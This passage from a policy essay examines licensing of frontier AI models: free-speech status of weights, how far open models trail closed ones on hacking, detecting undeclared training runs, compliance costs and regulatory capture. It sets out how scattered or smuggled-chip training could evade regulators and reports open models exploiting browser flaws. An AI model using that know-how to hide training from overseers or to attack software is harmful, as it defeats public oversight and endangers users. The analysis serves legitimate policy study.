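That opinion has no legal force because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government settled before they could rule (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). Other courts adopted similar reasoning anyway. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech.

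Rozenshtein thinks weights differ from source code because a programmer can read a page of code and understand the idea, while even an expert who reads a billion weights learns almost nothing without running the model or analysing it with other software. People mostly share weights so that a computer can do something with them, which makes them more like a machine part than an essay. The Ninth Circuit panel made a similar distinction when it limited its decision to source code and excluded object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

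The other side has two main arguments, which *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) applies to model outputs. The first is that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. The second is that a developer makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and decides how a model should respond. If these arguments hold, a rule that keeps a model from the public also withholds the model's answers. Rozenshtein accepts part of this, since the government couldn't ban a video game just because nobody reads its object code. But he notes that most people use AI models without needing the weights.

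Files for 3D-printed guns raise a similar problem, because they both describe an object and let a machine make it. The State Department ordered Cody Wilson, who had made the first such gun, to take his files down (Blackman, 2020, *The Right to Code and Share Arms*). In 2016 an appeals court declined to block the government's restrictions while Wilson's lawsuit continued, and one judge dissented on free-speech grounds.

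Courts could uphold a licensing requirement even if they treat model weights as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did. A licensing requirement could be defended similarly if it depended on whether a model can break into networks, but not if it depended on the political views expressed in the model's outputs.

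Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing regime to include First Amendment procedural protections regardless. These might resemble the ones the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The Court said that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time and, to ban a film, must go to court and prove that it is unprotected. A judge must then rule promptly.

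A law could treat the release of model weights separately, giving the regulator 60 days to review a release before it had to either persuade a court to block it or let it go ahead. The regulator would then have less freedom to wait for better evidence. Anthropic's draft bill, under which a court decides first, is closer to this approach than the July FRONTIER Act is.

The free-speech problem limits the design of a release licence more than it rules one out. The standard has to concern dangerous abilities, and officials can't have unlimited time or discretion to decide, but these are good rules for a licence anyway.

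### How far behind the open models are

An American licence can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. This matters more the sooner a foreign open model matches the best closed American one. In 2026, CAISI, AISI and the research group Epoch AI all estimated the gap. Epoch's October estimate for hacking was six to seven months, as reported in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

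| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind the closed frontier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | General | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

It is hard to say whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI put it at 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's October figure doesn't show that the gap has since widened, because Epoch uses different tests and the choice of tests affects the result a lot. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, so the private figures are probably closer to the truth.

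The gap also depends on the ability. In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at one kind of web programming, which led to headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed the strongest models at hacking. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest models achieved the most serious kind of attack, running any code the attacker chooses, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

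Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Real networks are harder to attack because, unlike the simulation, they have defenders who may notice the first few failures. Still, a model that usually fails can be dangerous if attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46.

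### What a few months are worth

Suppose important software has 1,000 serious flaws that a new closed model can find, and defenders using the model repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month. If an equally capable foreign model becomes available for download after six months, 377 flaws will be left at that point. If it became available after four months, 522 would be left.

If the American developer had published its weights on the first day, attackers could have exploited all 1,000 flaws. A release licence therefore helps a good deal, even though the foreign model arrives later. But if a two-month review also kept the model from defenders, they would have only four months for repairs, and 522 flaws would remain. The regulator should give defenders access to the model during the review.

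Repairs also have to reach users quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the corrected code, but users hadn't yet received the update. Attackers can use a fix to find the flaw, so repairing flaws faster can put users at risk if updates are slow.

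The months are worth much less against biological weapons, because vaccines and better detection of outbreaks take longer than that to put in place.

A government can also try to lengthen the gap. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) notes that Washington's complaints about Kimi concerned fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, rather than open weights. Better customer checks would address the fraud, and better export enforcement would address the smuggling. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) similarly argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

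Foreign developers may also delay releasing weights voluntarily. In August, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights on safety grounds. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese lab had publicly done this before. The delay was short, since by mid-October Epoch was ranking GLM-5.3 as the best open model for hacking.

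### Market access and mutual recognition

A country can require a licence from anyone who offers a covered model there, wherever the developer is based. The EU's AI Act already applies its duties this way. For an open-weight model, the rule could bind cloud companies that host it and businesses that build it into products. Foreign developers would then have a commercial reason to submit to testing, and domestic developers couldn't complain that the requirement applied only to them.

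Market-access rules mostly affect people who obey the law. They could keep a hospital from adopting a badly protected foreign model, but a criminal would download it anyway. The rules might reduce the danger a little further by leading a developer to delay publishing its weights to protect its sales in the country that imposes them, though a company with few customers there would have little to lose by publishing.

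American officials have considered blunter measures. According to SiliconANGLE, the Commerce Department looked at adding several Chinese AI labs to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would take the milder step of promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones. An article in Just Security argues for deciding model by model instead of imposing blanket export controls on open models, which is also how a release licence would work.

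Under **mutual recognition**, a regulator accepts another country's approval instead of repeating the work. Developers would avoid repeated reviews of the same model, and smaller countries wouldn't each have to build their own version of AISI. But one regulator's mistake could spread to all of them. For example, other countries had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the crashes, Europe's regulator did its own review and let the aircraft fly again about two months later than the FAA did.

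Drug regulators have a more cautious arrangement, in which the United States and the EU accept each other's factory inspections but each still decides which drugs to approve. AI regulators could likewise share test results and make their own final decisions, particularly since countries will disagree about how much risk to accept. The joint test of Kimi K3 shows that Britain and the United States can already do the technical work. An agreement would need rules on secrecy and an answer to Conner's question about whether the American framework lets companies share models with other governments.

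The United States and China would find it much harder to recognise each other's approvals. A Chinese filing shows that a chatbot passed tests of its answers, but an American official could learn almost nothing from it about the model's hacking ability. The two governments could still agree on a narrower rule, such as testing models for help with biological weapons before anyone publishes their weights. Both would benefit, because a pathogen released in one country could easily reach the other.

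Foreign developers therefore limit what a national licence can achieve. For hacking, it can give defenders more time, currently somewhere between four and eight months, but this helps only if they use it. For dangers that don't fade as defences improve, a national licence is a weak substitute for an international agreement.

### Developers who do not apply

A company might also train a covered model domestically without telling the regulator. Large runs are difficult to hide because they need many chips and a lot of power. At the speeds in the 1 March example, a 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,500 H100 chips and 45 megawatts.

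Regulators have four main ways to notice. Training spread over many sites affects each of them differently.

| Evidence | What it can show | Effect of spreading the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip sales | Who has bought enough chips for a covered run | The total stays the same, but officials may have to connect several owners |
| Cloud customer checks | Who rented computing power, how much and for how long | Each provider sees only part of the job |
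| Power use | Which sites draw enough electricity for a large run | Each site stands out less |
| Whistleblowers | What the computers are actually doing | More people are involved, though each may know less |

Chip sales are the best place to start, because a handful of companies design and make nearly all advanced AI chips. A register of large buyers would be fairly short, but it would go out of date as owners resold chips, and smuggling could leave large gaps in it. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, more than four times as many as the example run needs, although many different buyers presumably shared them.

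Cloud providers know who pays them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when those customers trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. A licensing law could extend these duties to domestic customers. If a developer rents from several providers, a regulator has to combine their reports to see the full training run. The law would therefore need a common way of identifying customers and a reporting threshold well below the licensing threshold.

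Electricity use is weaker evidence, because power records don't show whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. Spreading the work over ten sites would also reduce the average to 4.5 megawatts per site, which is ordinary for a data centre.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a training run is for, which the other evidence does not show. Suppose 200 people know enough to recognise an unlicensed run, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87%. With 20 people, it is only 18%. SB 53's special protections cover employees whose job is to manage serious risks, so a network engineer who noticed an undeclared run might have to rely on more general laws. A licensing statute could also protect contractors and cloud staff, and it could offer rewards, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does, paying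 informants 10–30% of what it collects in large cases.

### How large scattered runs have become

Big companies already train across several of their own data centres. Google did this for Gemini Ultra in 2023, and OpenAI did it for GPT-4.5, whose training probably took more than 10^26 operations. Such runs don't pose much of a detection problem, because each site is large and belongs to a company the regulator knows.

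Training over the ordinary internet, on computers that belong to many different people, is harder to oversee, but it is also done at a much smaller scale. One of the largest publicly known examples, Covenant-72B, came out in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters, and its contributors trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts its training compute at 6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12), or about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. This is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and less than a two-hundredth of the American one.

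Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest runs of this kind had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If the 20-fold growth continued from Covenant-72B, they would cross the EU's threshold around March 2027 and the American one around the end of that year. But the trend began from a tiny base, and each further increase needs many more contributors with good chips and fast connections. None of these projects was secret, and a regulator can easily find a public call for volunteers. It is unclear who among hundreds of contributors should hold the licence, but the organiser who chooses the model and sets the training task seems the natural choice.

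Better algorithms are a bigger long-term problem for licensing than training on scattered computers. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, after two years a developer could train a model as capable as the example run's with about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts at a single site. Thousands of ordinary businesses each use that much power.

Because developers can train models in secret, licensing works only for training runs that are still large enough for the regulator to find. For those runs, detection only has to be good enough that a company with investors, staff and customers would rather apply for a licence than risk getting caught. As a dangerous ability becomes cheaper to train, the regulator will catch a smaller share of the developers who have it, and protection will depend more on fixing vulnerable software and controlling the materials an attacker needs.

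## Effects on competition and the influence of large companies

Companies that apply for a licence have to pay for the work involved, and critics of licensing say this favours the largest companies. Their criticism usually combines three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance costs exclude small developers | Costs that are large next to the budgets of developers the law covers, and fewer newcomers once it starts | Costs that are tiny next to the cost of training, or a threshold that leaves small developers out |
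| Established companies shape the rules in their favour | Companies lobby for duties that hurt rivals more than themselves, and lawmakers adopt them | Companies fight the strictest bills and lose |
| Licensing concentrates control in a few companies and the state | Fewer developers at the frontier, or officials choosing who can use the best models | Newcomers keep getting licences, and published rules bind the officials |

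One claim can be true without the others. For example, a cheap licence that a president could cancel at will would not exclude anyone, but it would give the state a great deal of power.

### What compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates in detail the cost of complying with the EU's duties for frontier models, using the toughest version then under negotiation. The Future Society is a non-profit that wanted strict rules.

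| Training compute | Investment to build the model | Cost of compliance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^26 operations | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Between the two rows, compute rises 100-fold and investment about 33-fold, but compliance costs rise only 1.7-fold. Documents and quality management cost €360,000 whatever the model's size. The rest of the compliance cost covers an outside evaluation and five extra staff, who work for three months on the smaller model and just over five months on the larger one.

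Compliance costs are probably a larger share of the total investment in a model than The Future Society's estimate of 0.22%. Its investment figure includes the full price of the chips, which a company can reuse for its next model. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, spread that price over the chips' working life and estimate that the chips and staff for GPT-4 each cost tens of millions of dollars. If GPT-4 cost $100 million on that basis, compliance costs of about €1 million would be roughly 1% of that. The Future Society's estimate also leaves out the cost of waiting for a decision and the chance of a refusal.

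Estimates for the American reporting rule proposed in 2024 vary more. The official estimate is about 330 hours per company, or $50,000 at $150 an hour. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) cites the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who expected $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Her company doesn't train frontier models, but trade groups also told the Commerce Department that the official estimate was too low. Official paperwork estimates can be badly wrong in either direction. Government auditors found one that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high.

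Even at $815,500, reporting would add only 0.2% to the cost of the chips in the 1 March example, so reporting alone won't keep any developer from building frontier models. A full licence could cost far more, because it adds safeguards and delay.

### The same cost on different budgets

Suppose a licence costs every applicant the same amount. The table shows that cost as a share of what three developers spend on a model. The spending in the middle column is roughly what 10^26 operations cost at $2 per chip per hour.

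| Fixed cost of a licence | Developer spending $10 million | Developer spending $140 million | Developer spending $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| $5 million | 50% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| $50 million | 500% | 36% | 5% |

A $5 million licence is a minor expense for the largest developer and would probably finish the smallest. Delay has a similar effect. A laboratory with 40 staff who cost $250,000 each spends $2.5 million on them during a three-month review, perhaps with nothing to sell, while a large company goes on selling its previous model. Large companies also have the people already. In 2023 Microsoft had nearly 350 employees working on the governance of new technologies, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?*

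A developer that spends $10 million on computing can buy only about 7 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the European and the American thresholds. The developer that a fixed cost would hurt most therefore doesn't need a licence, at least for a model it trains from scratch. The greater concern is the developer just above the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, developers with smaller budgets will reach that point. If the price halved twice, 10^26 operations would cost $35 million, and a $5 million licence would add 14% to that cost. A developer spending $10 million would by then be above the European threshold.

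Phasing in the requirements would give companies less reason to keep their models just below the licensing threshold. A developer might only have to give notice at first, then run tests as its models get larger, and need a full licence only for the largest ones.

Exempting companies because they have little money is harder to defend, since liability deters those companies least. It would be better for the government to pay for their testing. At $2 million per model, testing one model from each of ten small developers would cost taxpayers $20 million.

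For now, training costs exclude far more companies than any licence would. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) estimates that training programmes at the current frontier cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that heavier duties are more acceptable because frontier developers are few and rich, so they can absorb the cost and the regulator has fewer cases to review. That argument holds only if the licensing threshold stays near the frontier.

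AI may also do some of the compliance work. LawAI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests writing rules that take effect only once AI can largely automate compliance with them. Automation would help with documents, but a small company would still have to wait for its licence and protect its model weights. Delaying the rules until then could also leave the public unprotected.

### What the large developers have asked for

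In May 2023, nine days after Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed the idea. He said a powerful model should have to meet safety requirements before deployment and that AI "will require a license". Microsoft's blueprint, *Governing AI*, also proposed that AI systems controlling critical infrastructure, such as power grids, run only in licensed data centres. Microsoft sells data-centre services, so this rule could have brought it customers, though the blueprint allowed infrastructure operators to build and license their own data centres. Smith supported licensing again that September in his Senate testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023).

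By 2025, leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to asking for policies that would help them grow and beat China, according to Axios (2025). Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", according to a comment quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by the newsletter thezvi.

Altman still held this position in June 2026, when he urged Congress to reject compulsory approval and give the Commerce Department more money and scientists for testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). OpenAI's framework that month included a compulsory test by CAISI, but the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that CAISI couldn't block a model that did badly.

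After the summer's incidents, OpenAI partly returned to its earlier position. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wanted mandatory national rules for a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", including independent assessments and incident reports. Start-ups would have none of these duties. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. Lehane wrote that governments should set standards for when development should slow or stop, but he did not call for licensing.

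Microsoft went further on 8 December with *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), which calls for compulsory government testing before release at the "true frontier". Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, reports that the company wants officials to be able to halt releases they consider too dangerous, and wants Congress to pass the law by mid-2027. The proposal would also bar private companies from working on AI designed to break encryption, and on self-improving AI with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight. Of the large developers, Microsoft is now the closest to its own 2023 position.

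### Whether this is regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Large developers have mostly not supported strict bills, which is evidence against the simplest charge of capture, that they want licensing because it keeps out competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 in 2024, although it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and so would have exempted most start-ups. Altman lobbied against compulsory approval in June 2026, and Anthropic's draft bill is weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

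Anthropic's draft law isn't designed to shut out small rivals. It would require the government to go to court to block a model, and it would let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects auditors under such a law to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Such low standards would help both large and small developers.

Microsoft is the strongest example for the charge that large companies support licensing to block new competitors. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, thinks its plan looks like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". But the compulsory tests would apply only to frontier models and would exempt open-weight models, specifically to spare smaller developers. A company trying to block new competitors would want a much lower threshold. Microsoft still has a financial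 interest in these exemptions, because it sells computing to many of the developers who would benefit.

The record better fits a subtler kind of capture, in which companies get lawmakers to require only what the companies already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. This could also happen without capture, because a cautious legislature might copy practices that companies have shown to be workable. The two explanations will be easier to tell apart if Congress takes up a strong bill and the companies have to say publicly which parts they want removed.

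In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout writes that companies have asked for protection from antitrust law, a regulator that deals only with AI, and a federal law that overrides state laws. Together these would remove the industry from much of the law that applies to everyone else. An AI-only regulator would also be easier to influence because it would hear mostly from AI companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart also criticize the large technology companies, but their *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) supports a new expert agency because stretching laws written for other industries to cover AI works badly.

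The export order against Anthropic also changed what companies wanted. According to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), executives who had supported President Trump's deregulation now called the improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Most of the companies' requests since then seem to be attempts to get predictable national rules that leave the release decision with the developer or a court. The companies do have influence, but it leads more to a weak licence than to one that shuts out competitors, and a weak licence seems the greater danger for Congress to guard against.

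### What other licences did to competition

Most economic studies of licensing concern occupations such as hairdressing, and their findings are of little use for understanding frontier AI. Licences for products, routes and facilities are closer comparisons.

The most notorious case of licensing that shut out competitors is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a newspaper column, notes that in 40 years the board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). The board asked whether the public needed another airline on a route, and existing airlines could argue that it didn't. Congress began dismantling this system in 1978, and dozens of new airlines started flying within a few years. They all still needed a safety certificate from the FAA, so the test of need, rather than the safety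 licence, had kept them out. An AI regulator should therefore have no power to consider whether the market needs another model.

Safety licences can favour large companies. In a 1990 study, the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the FDA's rules had sharply reduced innovation at the smallest drug companies. The largest companies became somewhat less productive in their research, but they gained more in sales from reduced competition than they lost from that decline.

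Ariel Stern's 2017 study of high-risk medical devices is probably the most useful study for AI licensing. The first company to bring a new type of device to the FDA waited about seven months (34%) longer for approval than the companies that followed. Small companies were less likely to go first. The technology's novelty explained little of the delay, but approval became markedly faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that type of device. Much of the burden therefore came from not knowing what the regulator required, which an agency can fix without lowering its standards.

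Restricting facilities has had milder effects in at least one case. Until 1996, Pennsylvania required hospitals to get permission before opening a heart surgery programme. David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Jonathan Kolstad found in 2010 that after the state dropped the rule, new programmes opened and more patients went to better surgeons, but the cost of the extra programmes roughly offset the benefits to society.

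These findings apply only partly to AI. The drug industry had many small companies that the 1962 rules could hurt, whereas the cost of computing already prevents nearly everyone from training frontier AI models. Requiring a licence for only the largest models would therefore remove few existing competitors. It could still discourage new ones, such as a laboratory with $200 million that is deciding whether to train its first covered model. Thomas's and Stern's results suggest that the delay and uncertainty would hurt this laboratory much more than Google.

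### Control by a few companies and the state

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and concluded that soon only the best-funded organisations could afford it. So power over frontier AI would be concentrated even without licensing. Ramzanali and Lenhart also blame this concentration on the government's failure to regulate the markets that AI depends on, such as cloud computing, search and the trade in personal data.

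Licensing also gives officials control over the release of models. When the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, about 20 companies could use the model 12 days before their competitors. That advantage was small, but a regulator that regularly chose the first users could decide which companies got ahead in other industries too.

According to Constantin, Smith told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the computing for the most advanced AI should perhaps be "in a national lab rather than at a company". This would keep any one company from controlling such a system, but it would give the government a monopoly.

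Lehane argues that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because frontier laboratories now largely set their own rules. He has a point, since a licence takes a decision away from an unelected chief executive. But unless courts, legislators and the public can see how officials use this power, licensing only moves it from companies to the government without making it less concentrated.

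### Using licences to punish or favour

Governments have been tempted to misuse licences before. In September 1972, as the Washington Post investigated the Watergate burglary, President Nixon was recorded saying that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licences. Within months, groups that included some of Nixon's supporters challenged the licences of the Post's two Florida stations. The company kept both licences, but the challenges still hurt it. Its publisher, Katharine Graham, later wrote that the defence had cost more than $1 million.

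An AI developer would be more exposed than the Post, because its main product could depend on a single decision, as Anthropic's did in June 2026. Smith told Fortune (2026) that Washington was right to act on a genuine security concern then, but was regulating frontier AI without the tools it needed. Officials could also show favouritism by approving a friendly company's model in two weeks and taking three months over its rival's, and each decision might look reasonable on its own.

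American discretion has already affected European customers. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no publicly released model that a company delayed or withheld from the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that American security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

### Ways to limit the damage

A high licensing threshold protects the smallest developers, and fees that rise with size would protect those just above it. Suppose a regulator costs $100 million a year and licenses five companies that each spend $3.3 billion on AI, plus a newcomer that spends $150 million. If all six paid the same fee, the newcomer would owe $16.7 million, or 11% of its budget. If fees were proportional to AI spending, it would owe $0.9 million, or 0.6%. The FDA similarly lets small companies apply for a waiver of the application fee for their first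 drug. The full fee was more than $4 million in 2025.

Public supercomputers would help researchers more than they would help companies competing with the largest AI developers. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has about 5,400 advanced chips. At the speed assumed in the 1 March example, the entire machine could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, which is above the European threshold but only a sixth of the American one, and nobody else could use it during that time. Such machines are better used to study and test existing models, so that universities can challenge what companies and regulators say about them.

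There is good evidence for limiting officials' moves to industry, for example by making them wait before they join a company they have regulated. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were lenient towards other firms they might have hoped to join. The effect was strongest when the firms were hiring. Patent examiners decide on applications much as a licensing officer would, and frontier AI developers are nearly always hiring.

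Publishing the reasons for licensing decisions guards against both regulatory capture and political misuse. A regulator that has to explain each decision finds it harder to treat similar models differently, and new companies can read past decisions to learn what to submit. The regulator can withhold details that would help an attacker and still say which requirement a model failed.

The licensing agency should also publish how long each decision took. If five companies each submitted a comparable model four times a year and the order of approval were random, the chance of a particular company coming last all four times would be 1 in 625. A company with that record would have good grounds to ask a court for an explanation. In practice the models would differ, and a riskier one may deserve a longer review, so the times could suggest bias but not prove it.
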